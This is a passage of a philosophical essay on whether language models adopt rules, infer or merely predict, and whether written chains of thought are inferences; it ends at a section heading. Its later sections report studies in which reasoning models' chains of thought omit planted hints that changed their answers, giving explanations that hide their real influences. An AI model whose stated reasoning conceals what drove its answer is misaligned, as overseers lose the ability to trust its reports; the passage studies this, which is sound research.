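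Kripke's example, which Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote from Padró, concerns a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances. Kripke tells him that all ravens are black, and he believes it, but he can't work out that a raven in a dark room is black. Kripke then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes that too. He agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is an instance of it. But when Kripke says that the first statement therefore implies the second, the man isn't sure he has to accept this.

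Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, set out the two inferences he would need to make:

- All universal statements imply their instances. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. So "All ravens are black" implies its instances.
- All ravens are black. This is a raven. So this raven is black.

Both are cases of universal instantiation, the rule that lets us infer a claim about one thing of a kind from a claim about everything of that kind. The man can't make the inference about the raven, and to use what Kripke told him he would first have to make another inference of the same form. Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. Any statement of it has roughly the form "if you have certain premises, you may draw a certain conclusion", and to apply this you have to reason from a conditional and its "if" part.

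Padró defines adopting a rule as accepting it and, because of that, starting to infer by it. She concludes that nobody can adopt the most basic rules, because people who already infer by them don't need to, and being told the rules can't get anyone else to start. She doesn't deny that someone could come to infer by them in another way. A blow to the head might cause this, but then the change wouldn't come from accepting the rule.

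Boghossian and Wright think this argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that people apply a rule by inferring from a statement of it. They doubt this because of cases like Boghossian's tennis player, who acts on a general intention without inferring anything. Second, it assumes that the man must have the ability before he hears the statement. Hearing it might give him, at the same time, the ability to instantiate both claims about ravens and the rule itself.

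They therefore offer a different argument, about what the man, whom Padró calls Harry, understands. Suppose Harry uses "all" to report what he sees, as in "All the biscuits on the tray are chocolate fingers", but never draws conclusions about single cases from it. Any statement of universal instantiation contains "all" or an equivalent, which Harry understands in his own limited way, so the statement can't direct him to inferences that go beyond that understanding. If he starts making them, the statement must have changed what he means by "all" without explaining the new meaning to him. Boghossian and Wright allow that a statement might trigger a new practice in this way, "miraculous though that might be".

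Other philosophers agree that telling Harry the rule won't help but draw a less dramatic conclusion. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (Lixandru 2025) argues that Harry lacks the concept expressed by "all", and that people acquire such concepts through activities, as children learn numbers by counting. Lixandru suggests games of seeking and finding for Harry. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts 2023) treats inferring as a skill. A coach could tell Harry which inferences to make, and when, until he could do it alone.

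### What a prompt can add

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the problem affects very few rules. Suppose someone has never concluded from "This paper is white" that something is white. We tell her that if a particular thing has some property, then something has it. She can substitute "white" for "some property" and use modus ponens to conclude that something is white. She needs modus ponens and the ability to fill in a pattern, but not the rule she is learning.

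Cohnitz and Nicolai think people could also learn rules for "and", "or" and "not" by being told them. Even an intuitionist, a logician who rejects the step from "not not P" to "P", could start making that step once told the rule. They add that every speaker of a language can already fill in patterns, since anyone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam". Boghossian and Wright would allow less, because a full statement of the rules for "or" may have to use "or". But both pairs allow for new rules stated in terms the learner already understands and can reason with.

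For a language model, this means that a prompt can add a very wide range of rules. A user could even add quus by typing in Kripke's definition. To answer 68 quus 57, the model has to substitute the two numbers for x and y, recognise that they aren't both below 57, and infer 5 from the "otherwise" clause. For 20 quus 30, it also has to add. A model that can do all this can compute quus, a function hardly anyone has ever used, without further training.

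A network that can't act on conditional instructions can't gain that ability from a prompt. If it couldn't act on "if this holds, do that" when the condition held, rewording the prompt would only give it another instruction it couldn't apply. It would have to get the ability from training, which adjusts the weights without stating any rule to the network. In that respect training is more like Devitt and Roberts's coaching than like Kripke's conversation about ravens.

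A prompt may also merely trigger an ability already in the weights, rather than supply a rule for the model to follow. This could be happening when a model reasons better after reading "Use modus ponens". We can test for this by changing the rule. Suppose a user replaces 57 with 60 throughout the definition of quus. If the definition guides the model, its answer to 58 quus 58 should change from 5 to 116. If the word "quus" merely triggers something the model learned from discussions of Kripke, the model will probably still answer 5.

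Users can also add a rule through examples, without stating it. In Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, language models saw lists of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", labelled to show which were "wudsy". They had to infer the rule, for instance that an object is wudsy if it is blue or small but not both. The models matched the way people learn such rules at least as well as Bayesian programs with built-in logical concepts did. Since nobody states the rule, the models don't have to apply a statement of it, but they still need some way of learning from the labels.

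### Familiar orders and new ones

Models learn in their weights during training, as well as from the context they are given. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues reported that models generalise differently from the two. Small networks trained on artificial data tended to apply a rule to new cases when using what they had learned in their weights, but relied on similarity to the examples when using the context. Models trained on ordinary language used the context in a more rule-like way. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models given further training on a set of statements often failed to reverse the relations in them or draw simple deductions from them, but did much better when the same statements were in the context.

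Russin and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in people and in networks using transitive inference, a task that pigeons and monkeys also seem to solve. Most people can say at once that windmills are larger than toasters, although they have probably never compared them. But if you are told that Leo is taller than Max, Max than Owen, and Owen than Zoe, you may have to go through Max and Owen to work out whether Leo is taller than Zoe. The researchers call the use of a stored order "geometric" and the step-by-step procedure "algebraic".

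The two procedures should lead to different mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right. Someone working step by step will then be right about neighbours 95 per cent of the time, about items three places apart 86 per cent of the time, and about items six places apart 74 per cent of the time. Someone who instead remembers each item's position on a line, with a typical error of one place, will be right about neighbours only 76 per cent of the time, about items three places apart 98 per cent of the time, and about items six places apart almost always.

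Forty adults learned the order in which some aliens preferred seven pictures. In training they saw only pairs that were neighbours in that order, and got feedback on their answers. The researchers then tested them on the same pictures with the clues hidden, and on new pictures with all the necessary clues in view. Accuracy rose with the distance between two pictures in the order when the pictures were familiar, and fell with distance when they were new. People also took much longer over distant pairs of new pictures, while response times for familiar pictures didn't depend significantly on distance.

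Small networks showed the same pattern, but the researchers had trained them to write out reasoning steps on problems of this kind. The language models had no such training. For familiar orders, the researchers asked about, for example, the populations of countries and the weights of animals. For new orders, they gave the models a list of names and said who was taller than whom. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar orders and fell with distance in new ones. When the models could write out their reasoning, nearly all needed more of it for distant pairs in the new orders.

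It is hard to see how a single procedure could get better with distance in one case and worse in the other, but accuracy alone is indirect evidence, so the researchers also altered the networks. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, they erased a pattern of activity that encoded the order of familiar items. The model became less accurate about familiar orders but could still reason its way to the right answers from the prompt. They then turned to the model's 4,096 attention heads, which carry information from one part of the context to another, and disabled the 32 that had attended most to the relevant statements. This made the model worse at reasoning from the prompt but hardly changed its accuracy on familiar orders. The small networks responded in the same way to similar changes. These results are strong evidence that the networks use largely separate mechanisms for recalling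 familiar orders and for reasoning from the prompt.

The two mechanisms can also conflict. In a second experiment, 99 adults read eight statements ranking animals by weight and had to answer according to them. They made more mistakes when the statements contradicted the real order. The researchers also tested language models on various real-world orders, which gave 110 combinations of a model and an order. In 81 of these, a model answering immediately did better when the statements matched reality than when they reversed it. Step-by-step reasoning improved the model's answers to the reversed problems in 98 of the 110.

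The networks' training determined which mechanism they acquired. Small networks that saw a few orders very often stored them in their weights, while networks that saw many conflicting orders learned to read the order from the context. With training between these extremes, a single network could do both. Another team including Chan had reported in 2022 that varied training data promotes in-context learning, and Russin and colleagues extended this result to step-by-step reasoning.

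The prompts in these experiments supplied premises, such as that Leo is taller than Max, but no rule for combining them. The models could chain the premises together because training had already given them a way to do so, which Kripke's man lacks. They needed no premises for familiar orders, where they resembled the monkeys that seem to consult a stored line. People do worse with greater distance when an order is new, and according to Russin and colleagues, no other animal is known to do so. This fall in accuracy suggests that the models use the premises one after another, though it doesn't prove that they make inferences in Boghossian's sense.

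### A written rule for addition

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher argue that testing a model on held-out questions, which it didn't see in training, isn't enough to establish which rule it has learned. Correct answers to new questions only lengthen the finite record of the model's answers, and the longer record still fits both addition and some version of quus. Testing on questions of a different kind from those in training, such as longer sums, extends the record but doesn't complete it. Many such tests also stay so close to the training data that passing them shows only that a model can cope with small changes.

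Barman and colleagues reject an appeal to the model's dispositions on much the same grounds as Kripke. They also argue that although a network of this type can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this doesn't show that it will learn the right one.

One paper proposes testing separately whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply one. It pairs each of 214 arithmetic word problems with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model must write a general formula for the original and then apply it to the variant. These tests are finite, so they don't answer Kripke's sceptic. But they can distinguish a model that fails to find the rule from one that finds it and misapplies it, which a score for final answers can't.

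They also tested how a model does when it is given the rule instead of having to find it. With a rule for addition, Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of sums right when the numbers had five digits and 39 per cent when they had 35. Only 24 of its 90 correct answers to five-digit sums came from carrying out the rule correctly.

The decline with length is weak evidence that the model wasn't following the rule. A model that made independent slips at the same rate in every column, and got 90 per cent of five-column sums right, should get about 48 per cent of 35-column sums right, since 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The actual figure is lower, but not by enough to suggest a sudden collapse. People also make slips when they add long numbers by hand, and we still say they were adding. The models in this research are also open ones, well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may carry out long procedures more reliably.

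The model executed the rule in the prompt correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct answers. The other 66 conformed to addition, but the model didn't reach them by following that rule. It presumably used ways of adding already in its weights, like those researchers have found in other models. Similarly, if a pupil got 90 sums right but used the method on the blackboard properly in only 24 of them, a teacher would conclude that the pupil could add without relying much on that method.

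A model given the rule for ordinary addition can easily be right without using it, because the model's habits lead to the same answers. To test whether the model uses the rule it is given, an experimenter could supply one that departs from those habits, such as a rule to carry 2 instead of 1. A model that added in its usual way would then give the wrong answer to every sum that involved carrying.

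### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to set a stated rule against habit. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper, and many people now use it to suggest that language models only recombine familiar patterns of words. The researchers described languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and gave the models no examples of correct output. A model that merely continued with likely words would tend to get the answers wrong.

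The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, and they varied the wording of nearly all the prompts. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but performance varied widely between models.

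One group of tasks compared prompts that merely contained some material with prompts that also told the model to use it. Changing those few words changed what the models did with the rest of the prompt, in the direction the instruction required. This bears on the Tortoise, who granted C but never acted on it. If a model only tended to reuse whatever words it had just read, the instruction should have made no difference.

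Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that models can sometimes act on the meaning of an instruction, but they do not take it to show that models understand instructions as people do. They also stress that familiar wording still strongly influences what models write. The results are preliminary and cover only some of the planned rules, and they refute only the extreme view that surface patterns among words explain everything a model does.

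Their results are compatible with those of Barman and colleagues. A model may take up a new rule from a description and still fail to carry it out over many steps, or abandon it when a habit makes the answer easier to reach. The invented languages also posed no adoption problem, however strange their rules, because the researchers described them in ordinary English and the models had already learned in training how to respond to words such as "every", "if" and "not".

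## Whether language models infer, associate or only predict

Someone could accept that models follow the rules of invented languages and still deny that they infer anything. A model might only predict which words come next. Or it might have thoughts of a kind but only associate them, as when the thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper.

### Evidence about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that language models don't think at all, which would mean that they don't infer either. Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument as two premises:

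- R1: If language models think, they are rational.
- R2: If language models think, they are not rational.

If both are true, language models don't think. "Rational" here means that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

The case for R2 depends on what a model's evidence is about. According to Stoljar and Zhang, if a model did think, it would start from beliefs about words, such as which tokens tend to follow which. If it then drew conclusions about the world, it would be confusing words with things, like someone who infers that the city of Boston has six letters because its name does. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

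In support of R1, Stoljar and Zhang describe an individual whose beliefs never entail or confirm what it concludes. They think it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker than to assume that it is a thinker this irrational. They allow that thinkers make the ordinary mistakes in reasoning that psychologists have documented.

One objection to R2 is that evidence about words often supports conclusions about the world. Someone who finds "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in several encyclopedias has good reason to believe it. She has to understand the words, and perhaps a model can't, but that would be an objection about meaning, not rationality. It also isn't obvious that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be about word statistics. Those statistics shaped its weights, much as patterns of light shape what a child learns to see, but the child forms beliefs about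 cups and dogs rather than about light.

Millière and Buckner describe a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the internal activity that represented one square, the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using something like a map of the board. Later work suggests that this map is a patchwork of local rules, and researchers still disagree about whether general-purpose models represent the real world in a similar way.

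Gottlieb and colleagues attack R1 instead. They argue that an irrational system makes incorrect inferences, that incorrect inferences are still inferences, and that whatever infers thinks. So if language models are irrational, they think. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues add that otherwise different theories of inference agree that inferences can be incorrect. On Boghossian's view, inferring involves taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, and a person can do this mistakenly, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, a mind could have an invalid rule built in and infer by it.

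Stoljar and Zhang could accept all of this. "If it is irrational, it thinks" and "if it thinks, it is rational" can both be true, as long as nothing reasons badly most of the time. To refute R1, Gottlieb and colleagues must show that a thinker could be wrong more often than right. Their argument is stronger when they ask why such an individual should not count as a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang's defence covers only an individual that never gets anything right, but R1 also rules out one that gets four inferences in ten right.

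### Plausible continuations

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) compares what models do with abduction, reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained. In a stronger form, the thinker compares several explanations and accepts the best. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and climbed out. A broken lock would favour the burglary explanation.

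Models do well on tests of which of two explanations fits a story better, but Floridi and colleagues hold that they do this without any abduction. People's writing is full of explanations, and a model trained on it learns what kind of thing tends to follow "because". When someone asks who first walked on the Moon, the model supplies the most likely continuation of the text and doesn't reason about the Moon landing. It can propose explanations but can't test them unless someone connects it to another system, so it can produce plausible falsehoods. Floridi and colleagues remark that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

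A person who had read only astrology would give such answers too, and we would say that she was reasoning from bad evidence. The point about testing is more important. Inferring means accepting a conclusion, whether or not one checks it. A detective who never checks his suspicion has inferred that there was a burglar only if he came to believe it, and a system that merely produces candidate conclusions may not accept any of them.

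Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the usual definitions of reasoning, as thinking about something logically and systematically, don't fit what language models compute. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that uses only the context x to assign a probability κ(y | x) to each possible next token y. Training makes these probabilities match the training text but doesn't enforce logic. According to Højer, when a model seems logical, it is because κ approximately reproduces regularities in that text.

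Højer proposes two measures of how close the approximation is. One is how much the probabilities change when someone rewrites the context in a way that makes no logical difference. The other is how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads "All ravens are black. Pip is a raven. Is Pip black?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 and "no" 0.03. With the premises in the opposite order, it gives 0.90 and 0.10. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the differences:

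½ × (|0.97 − 0.90| + |0.03 − 0.10|) = 0.07

In the worse case, the valid answer is 0.10 short of certainty. Language models don't score 0 on both measures, as a perfectly logical system would, and Højer concludes that their apparent reasoning reflects patterns in data. Højer prefers to call it "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from data, which doesn't require a thinker who accepts anything.

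The measures would make it easier to compare studies of how consistent models are. But people wouldn't score 0 on them either. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and that language models have the same bias.

Describing a language model as a Markov kernel also does not exclude logical rules. A theorem-proving program on an ordinary computer fits the same description, because its next state depends only on its current one. Its kernel gives one next state a probability of 1. The description specifies the probability of each output for each input, but not the process that produces the output, which is where a rule would have to operate.

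### Minds that only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues also doubt that models infer. They claim that if language models have mental states at all, those states probably follow one another only by association. They don't conclude that models don't think, because someone is still thinking when the word "unscrupulous" makes her think of lawyers. They also don't base their claim on neural networks' weighted connections, since a network could use such connections to carry out rules.

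Their test is instead whether a transition responds to reasons or only to extinction and counterconditioning. They consider four ways of changing what a trained model does.

- **Further training on text.** Suppose a model has seen only Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If it then trains on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will come to write "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as extinction.
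- **Training on human ratings.** A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" gets low scores and eventually stops. They count this as counterconditioning, with the low score in place of something unpleasant.
- **Changing the settings.** The "temperature" controls how readily the system picks less probable tokens. They compare adjusting it to fitting someone with an electrode that makes her think of food whenever she does mathematics. This would change her thoughts whether she had been inferring or associating, so it is no test of which she was doing.
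- **Chatting.** A user tells the model something, and its answer changes.

The last of these looks like a counterexample. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and the user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model may well give a different answer. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge that this is their hardest case, and they grant that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. Given that 1 maps to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7, a model can work out that 4 maps to 9, apparently by using the rule y = 2x + 1.

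They argue that the user's remark can rationally change the model's answer only if it becomes the model's own reason for changing it. A consideration can be a good reason for doing something without being the reason someone does it. For example, vegetables are healthy, but someone may eat them only to please her parents. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own reasons are her beliefs, the propositions she believes or facts in the world, but on all these views she has to believe something before it can be her reason. Beliefs are standing states, and a model's standing states would be in its weights. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the model can't come to believe what the user tells it and can't revise its answer for that reason.

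They also consider whether a message could change a model's answer rationally by directing its attention. They adopt Susanna Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer might attend only to certain parts of a CV because of a conclusion he drew from a prejudiced belief. To apply this view to a model, we would already have to know whether the model infers. They conclude that chatting with a model gives us no evidence that it infers.

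The argument is weakest in claiming that a model can't believe what is only in its context. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. A person with severe amnesia, who will forget a conversation within minutes, can still reason from what someone has just told her. The internal activity that a model computes from its context might be a judgement of this kind. It can affect everything the model writes for the rest of the conversation without any change to the weights.

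The fixed weights also make it harder to explain the revised answer as a change in an association. Extinction and counterconditioning change an association, usually over many trials, and in a network that would mean changing the weights. Here one sentence changes the answer while the weights stay the same, and Gottlieb and colleagues agree that this is neither extinction nor counterconditioning. To maintain that only those procedures change a model's transitions, they have to deny that the sentence gave the model a reason. That denial comes from a theory of belief, although the test was supposed to let us decide the question from behaviour.

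A defender of association could say that the user's sentence is just another cue, which triggers different associations because associations can depend on context. So a model that revises its answer when someone corrects it isn't necessarily inferring. Better evidence would come from cases where the cue stays the same but no longer gives a reason to revise the answer. The user might add that the remark about Baltimore was a line from a play set in an imaginary America. Zimmerman and colleagues found that models treat the same material differently depending on whether the prompt tells them to use it, which is evidence of roughly this kind.

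It is also doubtful that all training counts as extinction or counterconditioning. Under the same training procedure, Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised sums and then learned a general way of adding, so the fact that training can change a transition doesn't show that the transition is an association. Still, the associative view fits some of what models learn in training, such as the relations that Lampinen and colleagues' models often couldn't reverse. We would expect such one-way links if training had merely taught the models to go from one name to another.

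Gottlieb and colleagues mention evidence that networks of this type don't use variables, which would count against the view that they apply rules to the structure of thoughts. Millière and Buckner describe contrary evidence from a 2025 experiment. Researchers trained a network on short programs with chains of assignments, such as "x = 5, y = x, z = y", and asked for the value of a variable. The network relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but later developed a mechanism that followed the chain back to the number, whichever variables and values it contained. The experiment shows that such a network can learn to use variables when the task requires it, but doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text do so.

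### The case for inference

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, thinks it takes little argument to show that models infer, once we see that they don't merely repeat their training data. To illustrate, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. Even if a model answered such questions by copying passages from its training data, it would have to choose which passage to copy, and he regards that choice as a very hard inference problem. He requires only that a system regularly reach reasonable conclusions on a wide range of subjects without relying on memorisation, and he admits that this standard isn't demanding.

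In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues respond to the objection that a model is only predicting the next token. This would make talk of reasoning unnecessary only if explaining a model's output as prediction competed with explaining it as reasoning, and was the better explanation. They doubt both. An account of what someone's brain cells did doesn't usually show that she had no reason for acting. Predicting the next token also involves different tasks depending on the text. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small problem in logic. And because the prediction explanation fits any text a model could write, it doesn't help us foresee which problems the model will get right.

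Grzankowski and colleagues are similarly cautious about arguments from models' mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was the parent who died. But people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim outright that models infer. They defend attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but say that some other states, including rational deliberation, may require much more.

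In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) object that many sceptics move from the claim that a model is a text predictor to the claim that it is *just* a text predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is just that.

Cappelen and Dever's positive argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic, they argue, knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Finally, whatever can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions can reason. They think each step is reasonable unless there is strong evidence against it, but they don't insist that these connections are necessary truths.

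But something could seem to answer questions without reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. They point out that language models aren't like this, because the models produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. This is a good reply, but it appeals to how models work, and Cappelen and Dever hold that the answers to their questions don't depend on the details of a model's inner workings. If finding a lookup table inside ChatGPT would count against the claim that it reasons, at least some of those details matter.

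### What "statistical" describes

When people call language models merely statistical, they may mean that the models learned from patterns in text, or that their output is a set of probabilities. Both are true, but neither determines what procedure the model uses to get from the context to those probabilities. The network that learned addition modulo 113 first relied on memorised sums and later did the addition. At both stages it was learning from examples and giving each possible answer a score, so "statistical" describes both equally well.

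Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to predict them. The goal of training is not a full description of the resulting model, and later stages of training reward other things, such as helpful answers.

Randomness in a model's output doesn't settle the matter either. If the system always picks the most probable token, the randomness disappears, but the calculation that produced the probabilities is the same. Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that whether a process looks random can depend on how we describe it. They imagine a man who tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit if it comes up heads. His clothes seem random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin, but how it lands determines what he wears.

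The sceptic can still object that a particular answer came from its resemblance to training examples and not from a procedure that works on any subject. This is sometimes true. Millière and Buckner note that models capable of advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They also report evidence that models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, which other parts of the network can override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. If so, the same model may reason by a general procedure about one subject and rely on familiar content about another. To find out which it did in a given case, researchers have to vary the content of the problem or intervene in the network.

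Boghossian would have a further objection even if the procedure were perfectly general, because a general procedure can run without anyone taking the premises to support the conclusion. This objection applies equally to a theorem-proving program whose programmer typed in modus ponens by hand, so it does not depend on the use of statistics.

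## Whether written step-by-step reasoning is inference by the model

Models that write out their reasoning seem to have an answer to Boghossian's objection. Their chains of thought are full of words like "so" and "therefore", and sometimes contain remarks such as "that doesn't follow", which look like takings. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked models questions such as what the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon is. Suppose a model answers this one by writing:

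1. Tungsten's atomic number is 74.
2. Carbon's mass number is 12, so its atomic number is 12.
3. Wait, that doesn't follow. The mass number counts neutrons as well as protons, and the atomic number counts only protons. Carbon has 6 protons, so its atomic number is 6.
4. 74 + 6 = 80, so the answer is 80.
5. Let me check: 80 − 6 = 74. That's right.

Once step 1 is in the context, any later step can draw on it, whereas the visual system's assumption about light is isolated. Anyone who sees the chain can check it, and the model can revise it, as it does in step 3. That step also seems to express a judgement about support, and the model changes its claim about carbon accordingly.

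Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that imitating the way people think through a problem can itself be reasoning. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they hold can be purely behavioural. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can learn from what it has just produced and correct itself. People also learn to reason partly by imitating others, and often use methods whose principles they don't grasp. Kempt and Lavie don't credit models with understanding, and they describe simulated reasoning as brittle because it lacks common sense and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

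On that definition, the worked chain is reasoning. But the definition doesn't distinguish inferring a conclusion from reaching it in some other way. A student who has learned from a friend that the answer is 80 can write out flawless working ending in 80 without having inferred 80 from it.

*“Reasoning” Models, Philosophy of Inference, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, makes a related complaint about research on chains of thought. According to its abstract, this research has mostly looked at patterns of inputs and outputs and has rarely tried to define reasoning, while philosophers have concentrated on something like Boghossian's taking condition. The speaker accepts that philosophers risk making inference too intellectual, but sees practical reasons for engineers to consider the philosophers' richer notion when designing systems that can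 better judge their own reliability.

The written chain is an inference to 80 only if the answer is based on the steps. Researchers usually ask how faithful a chain is, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain can be faithful without being the basis of the answer, as it would be if the model had settled on 80 before writing anything and then described exactly how it did so. An answer can also be based on steps that omit part of the process that produced it, as experiments with planted hints show.

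### Planted hints

In these experiments, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They pick out the cases where the hint changes the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote plausible explanations that left out such influences. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which these models mentioned the hints they had relied on was often below 20 per cent, though much higher in some settings.

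Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small open models. At least 80 per cent of the chains failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer, for every combination of model, hint and question set. With two larger models, the figure fell as low as 65 per cent on one question set. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates of acknowledgement across several families of reasoning models, but the rate depended on how the researchers measured it. It was 69.7 per cent with one automatic judge and 82.6 per cent with another.

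Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had models write 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of a given number of chains would mention the hint. With 16 chains and a professor's opinion as the hint, this probability was close to 90 per cent for one model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probability can be that high even when most chains omit the hint. If each chain has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

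In their other argument, which is directly relevant to basing, they separated the effect a hint has through the chain from the effect it has on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads a question and the chain it wrote in response, and gives answer B a probability of 0.10.

- **Direct effect.** The researchers add a hint favouring B but keep the old chain. The probability rises to 0.30, so the hint's direct effect is 0.20.
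- **Indirect effect.** They remove the hint and substitute the chain the model wrote when it had seen the hint, although that chain never mentions it. The probability is now 0.45, so the effect through the chain is 0.35.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect through the chain was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. Results for the larger models were more mixed.

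So a chain can help to produce an answer while concealing why the model wrote that chain and not another. Similarly, a juror who dislikes the defendant may notice only the evidence against him and find him guilty because of it. She has inferred his guilt from that evidence, though her stated reasons don't explain why she noticed nothing else.

### Cutting, corrupting and unlearning steps

Another way to test basing is to interfere with the steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off each chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once. They used three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only chains that had made the model much more confident of its answer.

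Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the answer stayed the same from then on. With Google's gemma-4-26B, the jump typically came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the chain, and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 43 to 68 per cent. The researchers then changed numbers in some of gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump and hid everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95 per cent.

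The early steps therefore often affect the final answer. In many chains the model was at first confident of one answer and then switched to another, as it would if step 3 changed its answer from 86 to 80.

Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", because they have little or no influence on the answer. Many of these steps look like rechecking, as step 5 does. They do sometimes affect the answer, which changed in 28 per cent of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong. And a check that finds no mistake shouldn't change the answer. Someone who goes over a correct sum gets the same total, but her check was real if she would have changed the total on finding a mistake. To find out whether step 5 is a real check, researchers could put a mistake into step 4 and see whether the model catches it.

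The result of changing a step can be hard to interpret. If someone changes 74 to 73 in step 1 and the model answers 79, it has used the written number. If it still answers 80, it may not have used step 1, or may have replaced the wrong number with the right one stored in its weights.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the weights instead. They took one sentence from a model's chain, trained the model to give that sentence a lower probability, and asked the question again without letting the model write any steps. The model's answers to other questions hardly changed. Across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning some step changed the answer in 22 to 71 per cent of cases, while inserting a mistake into the text changed it in 16 to 65 per cent.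 The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model may have several routes to the same answer.

This is good evidence that the chains often reflected information the models relied on, but not that the models based their answers on the written steps, because they wrote none in this test. The researchers also could only use questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain. They asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the steps, so a step that reads like the crucial premise may not be the one that affects the answer.

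### Dots in place of words

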